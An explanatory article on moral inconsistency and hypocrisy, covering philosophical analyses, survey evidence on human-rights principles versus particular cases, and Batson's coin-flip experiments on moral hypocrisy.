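# Moral inconsistency: the gap between the principles people profess and what they do

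## What it means to fall short of one's own principles

Moral inconsistency is a conflict among a person's moral principles, or between those principles and the person's conduct. Moral principles are general rules about how people ought to act, such as "keep your promises", that are meant to hold for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. The difference between the principles a person endorses and what that person does is called the principle–practice gap. Philosophers have puzzled over this gap since Plato, whose Socrates denied that anyone who knows of a better course of action will continue with a worse one. Psychologists have tried to measure it with surveys, experiments and observation of everyday behaviour.

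Suppose a woman called Ruth sincerely says that no one should exploit a worker, and would be angry to hear of a restaurant that did. She pays the man who cleans her house $10 an hour, though the legal minimum where she lives is $15. Something is wrong here, but exactly what depends on what else Ruth believes.

### What can conflict with what

Suppose Ruth also holds that any wage is fair if two adults freely agree on it. Her cleaner agreed to $10. If a person can consent to exploitation, her two principles lead to opposite conclusions about his wage. If she also holds both without exception, she has contradicted herself, though she may not notice until a case like his arises. She could instead agree with the British philosopher W. D. Ross that a moral principle always counts for or against an act but that a weightier principle can override it. Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability,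 and the Problem of Specification* that the overridden principle keeps its force on this view. Ruth would then face a hard choice without contradicting herself.

A principle can also conflict with a judgment about a particular case. "No one should exploit a worker" and "it is all right to pay my cleaner $10, which is less than the legal minimum" contradict each other only if paying less than the legal minimum is exploitation. So a person who supports a general principle but opposes applying it to a particular case (the principle–application gap) may not accept that the principle covers that case.

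Suppose Ruth condemns her neighbour for paying $10 but excuses herself for doing the same. "He does wrong" and "I do no wrong" are about two people and two acts, so they don't formally contradict each other, any more than "he is tall" and "I am short" do. A contradiction follows only if we also assume that the two cases are alike in every respect that matters and that like cases should be judged alike.

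The last conflict is between a judgment and an act. Ruth judges that she ought to pay $15 and hands over $10. An act is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a statement. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, accordingly separates cognitive inconsistency, where a contradiction follows from a person's own claims, from practical inconsistency, where the person acts against what he or she proposes. (*Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", is the retort that the speaker does not live by the claim.)

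The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) tied moral judgment more closely to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he held that "I ought to do this" entails the self-addressed command "let me do this", and that anyone who sincerely assents to such a command obeys it if they can. On this view, Ruth either cannot pay $15 or does not fully mean that she ought to. Ordinary experience counts against this. J. L. Austin, Hare's Oxford contemporary, described a man at a college dinner who is tempted by the ice cream and takes two portions instead of one, calmly and without losing control of himself. Whether someone who breaks a principle really believes it is a separate dispute about sincerity and motive, and no one in it needs to treat a payment of ten dollars as a proposition.

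### Four names for the employer's fault

If Ruth thinks she ought to pay $15 and could afford to, but pays $10 every Friday because she would like the money for something else, she shows weakness of will, or akrasia. This means acting against one's own judgment of what one ought to do. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern discussion, gave three conditions, all of which Ruth meets: the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that ordinary speakers instead use "weakness of will" to mean giving in to a temptation that one had resolved to withstand. If Ruth had resolved at New Year to pay $15 from March, and in March talked herself into thinking $10 was fair, she would be weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic, since she would no longer judge that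 she ought to pay more.

Suppose the case is the same, except that Ruth wants her friends' good opinion and tells them she pays her cleaner properly. Psychologists call this moral hypocrisy. The article *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* defines it as the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the cost of being moral. The person one hopes to impress may also be oneself. The same article contrasts hypocrisy with "overpowered integrity", in which someone starts out meaning to do right and gives up when the cost becomes clear. The two can look identical from outside, because the cleaner gets $10 in both cases.

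Philosophers use "hypocrisy" more widely. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions, one centred on pretence and the other on seeking exceptions for oneself. Neither treats every lapse as hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein point out that people often change their minds or give in to temptation, and Aikin gives the case of a vegetarian who once ate a plate of ribs at a famous barbecue. She was weak, but she still meant what she said about meat. People can also accuse someone of hypocrisy without thinking the act itself is wrong. *The function of hypocrisy norms* (2025) notes that those who attacked Al Gore, the former American vice-president and climate campaigner, over his house and his flights were mostly commentators who normally see nothing wrong with large houses or jets. Similarly, a neighbour who wants to abolish the minimum wage could call Ruth a hypocrite.

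Fritz and Miller give the most careful version of the exception-seeking view in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*. They argue that a hypocrite is ready to blame others for breaking a rule that she has broken, but is not ready to blame herself, and has no justification for the difference. A person who blames others for a fault she shares is therefore not a hypocrite if she blames herself just as severely. Failing to blame herself for a past fault does not necessarily make her one either, since she may have forgotten it and be ready to condemn it if reminded.

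People can condemn others for what they do themselves without any pretence. Ruth might tell the whole street what she pays, denounce her neighbour for paying the same, and see no fault in herself. A clearer name for this is self-exemption, which means applying a principle to others but not to one's own similar conduct, without a relevant difference. A double standard is broader and covers any case in which someone judges like cases differently, whoever benefits. If Ruth condemns the neighbour but excuses her brother for paying the same, she has a double standard but has not exempted herself. Fritz and Miller give the example of a mother who scolds only one of two equally guilty sons.

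A charge of inconsistency holds only if the cases really are alike. Aikin imagines a child who protests at being sent to bed at 7:30 by a father who stays up late. The child's question is fair, but the father has a good answer because adults need less sleep.

### Universalisability

Universalisability is the thesis that a moral judgment commits the speaker to the same judgment of any relevantly similar case. Its two classic versions differ on where this commitment lies.

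For Immanuel Kant, the inconsistency lies in the will. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he argues that people may act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone. His best-known case is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan, so his maxim could not work as a universal law. Other maxims could exist as laws, but nobody could consistently will them. Kant's example is refusing ever to help people in need, because the person who refuses will some day need help. Ruth's maxim, "pay less than the minimum when the worker will not complain", looks closer to this second kind. A world of underpaid workers is possible, but someone who might have to live on a wage will find it hard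 to want such a world.

According to Kant, people who break a rule they accept do not will that everyone should be free to break it. They want the rule to stand, but take the liberty of "making an exception in our own favour", often "just for this time only". If they considered the act only from the standpoint of reason, their will would contradict itself. But they look at it sometimes from the standpoint of reason and sometimes from that of inclination, so Kant preferred to call the conflict an antagonism. He added that when we excuse our exceptions as small and forced on us, we prove that we recognise the law we are breaking.

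In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) argues that the commitment comes from the meaning of moral words. He presents universalisability as a logical thesis from which no substantive moral conclusion follows by itself. If two things are alike in every respect, one cannot be good and the other not, and a person who says "ought" of one case but not of an identical one has misused the word. The thesis gains force when Hare joins it to prescriptivity, the claim that a sincere "ought" entails a command. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the example that shows how. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B considers the judgment "I ought to put A into prison". By universalisability, B must then accept that anyone in his position ought to jail a debtor who will not pay, which means that C ought to jail B. By prescriptivity, accepting this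 means accepting the command "let C put me into prison". B cannot sincerely accept that command, so he must withdraw his original judgment.

C need not exist, because Hare asks B what he says now about an imagined case with the roles reversed. Ruth therefore cannot escape the argument by pointing out that she will never clean houses. She can escape it by saying that she simply wants to pay $10 and makes no moral claim about it, or by refusing to make any moral judgment. She can also be what Hare called a fanatic, someone so attached to an ideal that she would sincerely accept having it applied against her. The argument can undermine a moral judgment but cannot establish one.

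Alasdair MacIntyre denied that all moral judgments are universalisable, because a pacifist may say "I ought not to fight" and refuse, on moral grounds, to say that others ought not to. No one would find the pacifist's words meaningless, as we might expect if he had broken a rule of logic. Don Locke replied that the pacifist may be withholding blame from others, which he can do while still thinking they are wrong. Even if MacIntyre is right, his objection does not help Ruth. She said that *no one* should exploit a worker, so her principle itself covers everyone, whatever the logic of "ought" may be.

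Locke's deeper objection is that the thesis may be empty, because it allows different verdicts whenever two cases differ, and any two cases differ in some way. Furlan makes the same complaint about principles in medical ethics, arguing that it is a platitude that a judgment extends to relevantly similar cases and that the difficulty is saying which similarities are relevant.

### When an exception is legitimate

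Hare's answer was to use the role reversal a second time, as a filter on differences. Ruth's being Ruth cannot count, because a mere difference of identity is exactly what universalisability excludes. Any other feature she cites must be one that she would let count when someone else has it and she is on the receiving end. This gives a usable test: **an exception is legitimate if it cites a relevant difference that the person would accept with the roles reversed.**

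Ruth might say that the law is meant for companies, not private households like hers. If she would accept $10 an hour as a cleaner in someone's home for work that a company down the road must pay $15 for, she holds a position that others can dispute. If she would reject the distinction as a cleaner, she is making an exception for herself.

"Accept" here means accept as justified, not enjoy. Kant rejected the everyday maxim "do not do to others what you do not want done to you" as a supreme principle partly because a convicted criminal could use it to argue against the judge. But a judge who would hate to go to prison can still accept that another judge ought to send her there if she committed the same crime.

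The test relies on the honesty of the person taking it, which is its weak point. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy* reports three experiments in which people who wanted to attack an opponent looked for comparable actions that would expose an inconsistency, while people who wanted to defend an ally denied that the actions were comparable. Ruth has a similar motive to defend herself. Imagining the reversal makes a convenient distinction harder to keep up, but her bias can still affect how she imagines it.

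It also has to leave room for principles to become more detailed. The philosopher Henry Richardson called this specification, and Furlan sets out his conditions for it. Whatever satisfies the specific rule must also satisfy the general one. The specific rule must add detail about who, when, how or by what means, and not just make an exception. The additions must also be relevant to the purpose of the original rule. In Furlan's example, "respect patients' autonomy" becomes a rule that doctors whose patients can no longer decide for themselves must follow the instructions those patients left while they still could. Ruth could specify her own principle as "no one should exploit a worker, and whoever hires household help must pay at least the legal minimum for every hour worked", which is narrower than her original principle but still binds her.

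"No one should exploit a worker, except me" plainly fails as a universal principle because it exempts a particular person. "No one should exploit a worker, except householders with a green door and one cleaner on Fridays" is universal in form, since it mentions no individual and a universal rule may be as specific as one likes. It still fails, because green doors have nothing to do with why exploitation is wrong, and because Ruth would not take the clause seriously if an employer of hers proposed it. Real cases are less clear-cut. "Unless the employer is poorer than the worker" concerns something morally relevant, and a reasonable person might accept it from either side. Furlan doubts that specification can both preserve a principle and change its content, and argues that no finite list of clauses could capture every morally relevant circumstance. If so, some of Ruth's exceptions will call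 for judgment, and a researcher using a questionnaire will misclassify a few of them.

### Terms for reading the experiments

An effect size measures how large a difference is, while a significance test only assesses whether chance could easily have produced it. The most common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. Suppose researchers are testing moral licensing, the hypothesis that recalling a good deed makes people behave worse afterwards. They ask two groups of householders to set a cleaner's wage, and one group first recalls a good deed. That group offers $13 on average and the other $15, with a standard deviation of $4 in each, so d = (15 − 13) / 4 = 0.5. If offers follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the second group offer more than the average member of the first. A variant, g,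 corrects d for a bias in small samples.

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. Without it, they can compare wages, tips and hours, then men and women separately, and report whichever results are significant. With twenty independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent.

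A replication repeats a study with new participants to see whether the result returns. One failure proves little, because small studies often miss real effects. Detecting a standardized difference (d) of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a d of 0.2 takes nearly 400. A failure across many laboratories that follow one protocol with thousands of participants is much stronger evidence against the effect.

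Publication bias occurs when positive results are published more often than null ones, which inflates the average published effect. Suppose the true effect size (d) is 0.2 and many teams each test 20 people per group. Only teams that find a d of about 0.64 or more will get a significant result in the expected direction. If journals print only these results, readers will see an effect more than three times its real size, even if every team reports its data honestly.

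These terms can be used to ask why the gap arises: whether Ruth judges her own conduct more gently than her neighbour's, feels that her good deeds entitle her to some leniency, or never thinks of the principle and her pay packet together. What her $10 reveals about her or the principle is a separate question. It might be evidence that she does not believe what she says, that the principle is too demanding, or only that she wants to keep the other five dollars.

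## Surveys of support for human rights in general and in particular cases

The main evidence for a principle–application gap comes from asking people about a general rule and then about a case that seems to fall under it. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) did this by interviewing a random 1 per cent of the registered voters in each of two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. Political theorists of the time often wrote that democracy depends on near-unanimous agreement about its basic principles, and Prothro and Grigg wanted to know whether Americans agreed to that extent.

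### Two American towns

In a survey of voters in two towns, between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each of five general statements, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions" and "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy". Ten other statements applied the same principles to local cases. One read "A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor of this city". Others concerned a speech against churches and religion, a Black candidate for mayor, and a referendum on a tax-funded project in which only taxpayers could vote. Neither town had 90 per cent of its voters on the same side of any of the ten, and on six of them between 25 and 75 per cent of voters in each town agreed.

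Most voters in both Ann Arbor and Tallahassee would have kept a Communist off the ballot, refused office to one who had legally won, and let only taxpayers vote in a referendum. In Tallahassee most would also have stopped a Communist from speaking in favour of Communism. Better-educated voters followed the general principles more closely on every item, but even among them 75.8 per cent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote in the referendum.

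These two percentages are large enough to show that people in the poll gave conflicting answers. If 95 per cent of a group want every citizen to have an equal chance to influence policy, and 76 per cent would keep non-taxpayers out of a referendum, at least 71 per cent must hold both views. Two percentages that added up to 100 or less would not show this, because different people might have given each answer.

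Prothro and Grigg argued that limiting votes on tax-funded projects to taxpayers contradicts the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, if that principle is taken without qualification, because non-taxpayers are citizens too. They granted that the limit might be good policy. But a voter could accept both the principle and the limit, thinking that an equal chance to influence policy over the years does not require a vote on every question. Their scoring of another item is more doubtful. They counted it as democratic to agree that the American Medical Association may try to increase doctors' influence by getting them to vote as a bloc. Someone who objected because a bloc gives doctors more than an equal chance was applying the principle, but Prothro and Grigg scored the answer as a breach of it. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic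 Creed*, later attacked the study on theoretical and empirical grounds.

### Five news items in Geneva

Staerklé and Clémence (2004), in *Why People are Committed to Human Rights and Still Tolerate Their Violation*, avoided part of this difficulty by taking existing written principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. They wrote short news items in which an authority appeared to break one of them. The items usually included a detail about the victim that could serve as an excuse.

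In the first of their two studies, 166 pupils aged 14 to 16 at a secondary school in Geneva marked each action on a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 7 (unacceptable). Every item came in two versions with different victims, and each pupil read one version. The pupils then marked, also out of 7, how far they agreed with the five rights themselves. These were the average marks for the news items:

| What the authorities did | Victim in each version | Average condemnation |
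|---|---|---|
| Police searched a woman's home without a warrant | Suspected heroin dealer / suspected shoplifter | 4.11 / 4.92 |
| An American court sentenced a 17-year-old to death | Murderer of a man / rapist of a small girl | 4.89 / 3.55 |
| A party proposed ending free primary schooling for some children | Immigrant children / disabled children | 4.47 / 5.04 |
| The Swiss government refused a dissident asylum and deported him | Algerian / Chinese | 4.24 / 4.54 |
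| Officers or teachers kicked people and gave them electric shocks | Young soldiers / school pupils | 6.76 / 6.77 |

Pupils' average agreement with every right was above 5.5, but a few pages later in the same booklet, their condemnation of four of the five violations was below 4.75. Who the victim was made a difference in the first three rows, where the test statistics imply effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.45 for the search, 0.65 for the death sentence and 0.3 for schooling. The dissident's nationality made no reliable difference. Each pupil read only one version, so these are differences between groups and do not show that any individual pupil excused the search of the dealer and condemned the search of the shoplifter.

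The electric shocks were the exception, as pupils condemned them more strongly (6.77 on average) than they agreed with the right not to suffer such treatment (6.23). Staerklé and Clémence suggest that this prohibition belongs to the core of what people understand by human rights. They add that the victims had only disobeyed an order or a request, and that pupils might have condemned the shocks less if the victims had done something worse. The higher score for condemnation also shows a weakness in the measure. Agreement with a sentence and disapproval of an act are different quantities, even if both run from 1 to 7, so subtracting one from the other does not measure anyone's inconsistency.

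Some pupils may not have connected the cases with the rights. When the researchers asked them to write from memory which right went with which news item, 57 per cent on average made the intended link. For the item about the death sentence, 54 per cent thought of the right to life when the young man was a murderer, but only 25 per cent when he was a rapist.

Staerklé and Clémence attribute the gap to two ways of judging. People who judge by rights consider the authorities' treatment of a victim separately from what the victim did, while people who judge by context ask what the victim deserves, so an unlawful search of a drug dealer looks to them like a fair punishment. Their second study, with 86 pupils aged 16 to 20, tried to distinguish these two groups. The pupils read about a warrantless search of a suspected drug dealer, a refusal of asylum and a council that ended free schooling for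 disabled children. They typed the first three words or phrases that came to mind about each case, and later labelled them positive, negative or neutral. Staerklé and Clémence classed the 51 pupils with at least three negative labels for every positive one as judging by rights, and the other 35 as judging by context. The most common reaction was "unjust" in the first group, and "normal" and "fair" in the second.

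The rights group condemned the search at 5.20 out of 7, and the context group at 3.83. For the refusal of asylum, the ratings were 5.06 and 4.09. The difference over schooling (6.00 against 4.97) fell just short of statistical significance. These results support the explanation less strongly than they appear to, because a pupil who reacts to a search with the word "fair" has already approved of it, so the grouping and the rating partly measure the same judgment. The first study is better evidence that deservingness matters, because it changed the victim and kept the violation the same.

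In both studies, half the pupils believed they were answering questions about human rights and half about the news. Surprisingly, the human rights label made pupils more tolerant, lowering condemnation of the search from 4.89 to 4.12 in the first study and from 5.07 to 4.19 in the second. Staerklé and Clémence suspect that Swiss pupils associate human rights with wars and distant regimes, so the phrase seems out of place in a story about the local police. The effect appeared in three of the five items in the first study and only for the search in the second, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gap between general support and judgments of particular cases.

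### Whom people leave out

Both studies relied on small groups of pupils from French-speaking Switzerland. In 2015, Staerklé, Clémence and Spini returned to the subject in *A Social Psychology of Human Rights Rooted in Asymmetric Intergroup Relations*, using a large representative survey that Dominic Abrams and colleagues had carried out in Britain. Between 15 and 30 per cent of British adults said they supported equality for all groups but gave more weight to the rights of groups that attract compassion than to those of groups that the majority sees as a threat. Staerklé and colleagues conclude that people support human rights in the abstract but exclude "bad individuals" from them. In the terms of the previous section, this is a double standard rather than self-exemption, because the people who benefit are usually not the respondents.

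Opinion on torture is the clearest case outside the classroom. GlobeScan's *Attitudes to Torture* (2014) reports a poll of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, in which 82 per cent wanted clear rules against torture and 36 per cent thought it could sometimes be justified to protect the public. At least 18 per cent must have given both answers. Amnesty International (2016), which commissioned the poll for a campaign, reports that 57 per cent strongly favoured the rules, while only 12 per cent strongly agreed that torture could be justified.

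Support for exceptions to human rights, such as allowing some torture, can change faster than one would expect of a settled principle. The news site Rappler reported a 2016 Red Cross poll in which 48 per cent of people in 16 countries called it wrong to torture enemy combatants for military information, down from 66 per cent in a similar poll in 1999. Staerklé and colleagues point out that between 2006 and 2008 support for allowing some torture grew in India, Turkey, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, while support for an absolute ban grew in Mexico, Spain, China, Indonesia and Britain. McFarland (2015), in *Culture, Individual Differences, and Support for Human Rights*, found strong endorsement of human rights across the world, but also that events in a particular country can weaken or strengthen it.

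GlobeScan asked about the rule and the exception in separate statements. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to human rights* (2019), a poll of 17,000 people in 24 countries made with King's College London, let respondents choose between them. Thirty-eight per cent thought that their country should never break international human rights law, 21 per cent that it should do so in extreme circumstances, and 22 per cent that such law should be only one factor among others. More people therefore accepted exceptions (43 per cent) than wanted an absolute rule. Some of the people who appear inconsistent in other surveys have probably never believed in the unconditional principle that researchers attribute to them.

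*I agree with LGBT rights, but…*, a study of attitudes to same-sex marriage in Taiwan, uses the word "hypocrisy" for people who support gay rights in general but oppose legal steps to put them into effect. Compared with consistent supporters, these people were more often men, and were older, more authoritarian and more attached to hierarchy between groups. They differed from openly prejudiced people only in age, and only slightly. This is some evidence that their general support was shallow, but it does not show that any particular person was pretending, since someone can sincerely think that marriage is not among the rights in question.

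### What people will pay

*Global Human Rights* (Myers and Sewell, 2003) describes a survey of more than 200 people by Sam McFarland, a psychologist at Western Kentucky University, and a student, Melissa Mathews. McFarland asked whether people who endorse human rights also want their country to make sacrifices for them. He and Mathews distinguished endorsement (agreeing that rights are important), commitment (how much the nation should sacrifice to protect rights abroad) and restriction (the wish to take rights away from groups such as Al Qaeda). The three were largely independent, so a person could score high on endorsement and low on commitment.

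McFarland measured commitment to human rights by describing real events and asking what the United States should have done. For the Rwandan genocide, for example, the choices included sending troops, providing supplies for a United Nations force, and doing nothing if American interests were not at stake. People with more education, more concern for global issues and more advanced moral reasoning tended to be more committed. People who were more ethnocentric or authoritarian, or who favored social dominance, tended to be less committed and more willing to restrict the rights of others.

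Staerklé and colleagues object that these questions measure support for American intervention abroad. A pacifist, or someone who doubts that foreign troops do much good, would get a low score without caring less about Rwandans. "Everyone has a right to life" also leaves open who must protect that right and how much they must sacrifice to do so, so a person can accept it and refuse to send soldiers without contradiction.

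In *Human Rights and Public Opinion*, Hertel, Scruggs and Heidkamp (2007) report a November 2006 poll of 508 Americans, of whom 64.5 per cent said that a minimum standard of living is a right that no one should ever violate. When asked how much more they would pay for a $20 sweater if they knew its makers worked in safe conditions, 62 per cent offered at least $5 more.

Support for the right was only weakly connected to willingness to give money. Among those who said that everyone has an inviolable right to a decent living, 65 per cent offered $5 towards the conditions of the person who knitted their sweater, compared with 54 per cent of everyone else. So about a third of those who called the right inviolable would not promise even $5. Non-white respondents supported the right more often than white respondents (70 per cent against 62) but offered the money less often (53 per cent against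 65), and differences in income did not explain this.

This comes closer to the case of Ruth and her cleaner than anything else in the survey literature, but it still measures only what people promise a telephone interviewer. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that such answers are "cheap talk", since ethically labelled goods had less than 1 per cent of sales in many sectors. They reply that few shops stocked these goods, so low sales don't prove that buyers would have refused them. Both points seem right, and a telephone poll can't show which better explains the low sales.

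### Testing one scenario

A Geneva pupil might support the right to privacy and condemn the search of the suspected shoplifter, but tolerate the search of the suspected heroin dealer. Her exception is legitimate if she can cite a relevant difference between the cases that she would accept even if the roles were reversed.

The pupil might say that the dealer deserved it, especially since the news item ends with the police finding evidence. But when the police arrived at seven in the morning, they had only a suspicion, and warrants exist so that a judge can examine a suspicion before the police act on it. If the roles were reversed, the police would suspect the pupil of dealing heroin, perhaps wrongly. If she would insist on a warrant then, she cannot consistently make an exception for the dealer.

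Or she might say that heroin kills people, and that a dealer can flush it away while the police wait for a judge. This reason applies to anyone under the same suspicion, and she could honestly accept it if the police searched her own home. She has then made her principle more specific: the police need a warrant to search a home unless waiting for one would let someone destroy evidence of a grave crime. Others may dispute that rule, but she is not inconsistent in holding it.

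Either reason could lead her to circle the same number. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask why she circled it and then ask her about the reversed case. None of the surveys above did this. The one-word reactions in the second Swiss study come closest. "Fair" sounds more like the first reason than the second, but "normal" could fit either.

The wording of the Declaration leaves some room for the second kind of answer. Article 12 protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, and a pupil may think that a search on strong suspicion is not arbitrary. Article 14 concerns asylum from persecution, but the Swiss government in the news item denied that the dissident's life was in danger, and a pupil who believed this had no reason to see a violation. Article 5, on torture and degrading treatment, contains no such qualification, and the pupils condemned breaches of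 it almost unanimously. Schooling does not fit this pattern. Article 26 makes elementary education free for everyone, and it is hard to think of a relevant difference that would let a council charge immigrant children but not disabled ones.

### Easy agreement and other people's conduct

Agreeing that everyone has a right to life requires no sacrifice, and disagreeing would sound monstrous. *Predictors of perceptions of human rights violations during the Chilean social outburst* notes that general support for human rights can become a "valence issue", on which nearly everybody takes the same approved side, while people remain open to ignoring rights for particular groups. The form of the question also affects the answers. When Hertel and colleagues let respondents say that a right was desirable but could give way in some circumstances, just over 70 per cent called freedom from torture inviolable.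 That is well below the 95 per cent or more who agreed with Prothro and Grigg's general statements, though the two polls differ in too many other ways for an exact comparison.

The support people express for human rights in surveys has some connection to what their governments do. *International Differences in Support for Human Rights* (McFarland, 2017) found that countries whose citizens express more support for human rights have also ratified more of the United Nations' human rights conventions. Public opinion may have influenced the governments, or the governments may have shaped opinion.

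A more serious limitation is that almost all these questions concern the conduct of authorities, so they cannot show whether respondents would themselves violate the rights they support. The Geneva pupils judged police officers, courts and governments, and McFarland's respondents judged American foreign policy. Self-interest can still affect such judgments indirectly. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Long (2017), in *Voters get what they want (when they pay attention)*, argue that citizens of countries that give foreign aid are reluctant to see their government punish abusive regimes that are useful to it.

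People sometimes behave better than their survey answers suggest. In Tallahassee, 42.0 per cent of the voters Prothro and Grigg interviewed said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months before the interviews, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg attributed this partly to apathy, because the people with the least democratic opinions were also the least likely to act on them.

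## Experiments on how people judge their own conduct and that of others

People can endorse a principle in a survey without giving anything up. To see whether they follow it, a researcher has to put them in a situation where they benefit from breaking it and record what they do. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues began publishing experiments of this kind in 1997, and other researchers still use versions of their design.

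### Dividing two tasks

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes an experiment in which Batson's team told participants that they were studying rewards and performance. There were two tasks, an easy one that earned a raffle ticket with a chance of winning $30 and a tedious one that earned nothing. Each participant had to take one task and leave the other to a second participant, whom they would never meet and who would not know that anybody had chosen. The first participant decided alone, behind a closed door.

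Sixteen of 20 participants took the good task, and only one called that the moral thing to do. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who took the good task rated their choice 4.4 on average, while those who took the dull one rated theirs 8.4. Psychologists would not call this alone hypocrisy, because the 16 made no effort to look fair and more or less admitted that they could have done better.

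Batson's team then gave new participants an easy way to be fair. They mentioned that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance of the good task, and they supplied a coin in a sealed wrapper that participants could use if they wished. Half of them used it. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports that nine of the ten who chose the coin ended up with the good task, as did 90 per cent of those who ignored it.

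Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of these give exactly nine wins and one gives ten, so if everyone tossed honestly, the probability that nine or more of the ten people would get the good task is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. If five of the nine who took the good task won it fairly, as one would expect, then four of the five losers took it anyway. Nobody can tell which four, because any one person who reports a win may be telling the truth.

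Using the coin did not make partners more likely to get the good task, but it improved the participants' opinion of themselves. Participants who got the good task after using the coin rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without the coin. In a version where the partner would hear how the participant had divided the tasks, 80 per cent used the coin, but partners still got the good task no more often.

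Participants behaved differently when being fair meant risking electric shocks for poor performance. Only 30 per cent used the coin, and everyone took the good task. This looks more like what *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* calls overpowered integrity, because most of these participants no longer tried to look fair.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

A participant might toss the coin without first settling what each side meant, then decide that heads had meant the good task. Batson's team therefore repeated the experiment with each side of the coin labeled to show whether the participant or the partner would get the good task. The results did not change.

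Another possibility was that the people who cheated had not been thinking about fairness. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002) and found no support for it.

The researchers also addressed a problem with the self-ratings. Some of the people who "won" the toss had won honestly, and their justifiably high ratings might have raised the group's average. To tell them from the cheats, the researchers put differently coloured labels on the coin and watched through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. Sie reports that participants who tossed the coin, lost and took the good task anyway rated their choice at 5.56, while those who took it without tossing rated theirs at 3.89. The honest winners therefore do not explain the higher ratings. However, 5.56 is only just above the middle of the scale, and people who had fully convinced themselves of their fairness would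 probably have rated themselves higher.

The same study examined why questionnaires on how much moral responsibility people feel had failed to predict who would act fairly in this task. One possible reason was that some people who took the good task had won it honestly, which might have blurred the comparison. Batson and colleagues found no support for that explanation either.

*Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways people could cheat and still feel fairly moral. They can misperceive what they did as moral, or they can avoid comparing it with their standards and so never notice the inconsistency. Labelling the coin made misperception harder but did not change the results, which suggests that people avoid the comparison.

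To test the second, the researchers hung a mirror in the room, because experiments in the 1970s had found that people who see themselves in a mirror cheat less. With the mirror in place, the coin flips came out fair. Even among participants who did not flip the coin, the share who took the good task dropped to 62 per cent.

That result held when the researchers had also reminded participants of the equal-chance principle. With the mirror but without the reminder, some of the suspiciously lucky results returned, and participants gave unusual answers about what morality required. Four said it was most moral to take the good task themselves, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Only three named a random method. Batson's team concluded that people who can neither cheat comfortably nor avoid examining their own conduct will pick a standard that fits what they want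 to do.

The mirror findings are less certain than the coin findings because the groups were small. With ten people in each of two rooms, even nine good tasks in one room and five in the other would not be a statistically significant difference by the usual standard.

### The coin in larger samples

Dong and colleagues ran three online studies with a total of 1,151 people. The tasks were sets of arithmetic problems that took 5 or 20 minutes. Participants could take the short task, take the long one, or let a randomiser decide. The randomiser was their own coin in the first and third studies and a computerised device in the second. Everyone then reported the resulting task assignment.

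A simple formula estimates cheating from these reports. If half the users lose by chance and every winner keeps the good, short task, then when a share *p* of users have that task, a share 2*p* − 1 of the losers misreported the result. The table also includes a study by Lönnqvist and colleagues, in which people used a coin to divide money.

| Study | Used the coin or randomiser | Ended up with the better outcome | Estimated share of losers who misreported |
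|---|---|---|---|
| Batson's first coin experiment | 10 | 9 (90%) | 80% |
| Lönnqvist and colleagues, study 1 | 26 | 26 (100%) | 100% |
| Dong and colleagues, study 1 | 101 | 69 (68%) | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, study 2 | 233 | 205 (88%) | 76% |
| Dong and colleagues, study 3 | 242 | 168 (69%) | 39% |

If participants had reported honestly, each of Dong's results would have occurred less than once in a thousand times. Batson's basic finding has therefore held up well in much larger samples. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the losers in two of the three online studies seem to have told the truth. Counting everyone, with or without a randomiser, 77, 85 and 81 per cent of participants in the three studies got the short task, close to the 16 out of 20 in Batson's first experiment.

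Dong's team also tested whether people who feel morally superior behave any better. In the first study, they asked some participants to recall a time when someone else had acted indecently and they themselves had behaved well. Across the three studies, feeling superior made people less likely to openly take the short task, especially if they identified strongly with moral values, but no less likely to cheat once they had chosen the randomiser. The evidence for the difference in open choices is modest. In the first study, it rests on a statistical interaction that only just reached significance, and the simpler comparisons within that interaction were not significant.

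### Self-deception or a show for others

In Batson's account, participants want to appear moral to themselves. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, argue instead that hypocrites know what they are doing and want to look good to other people. They added Batson's coin flip to the dictator game, in which one player, the "dictator", decides how to split a sum of money with another player who has no say.

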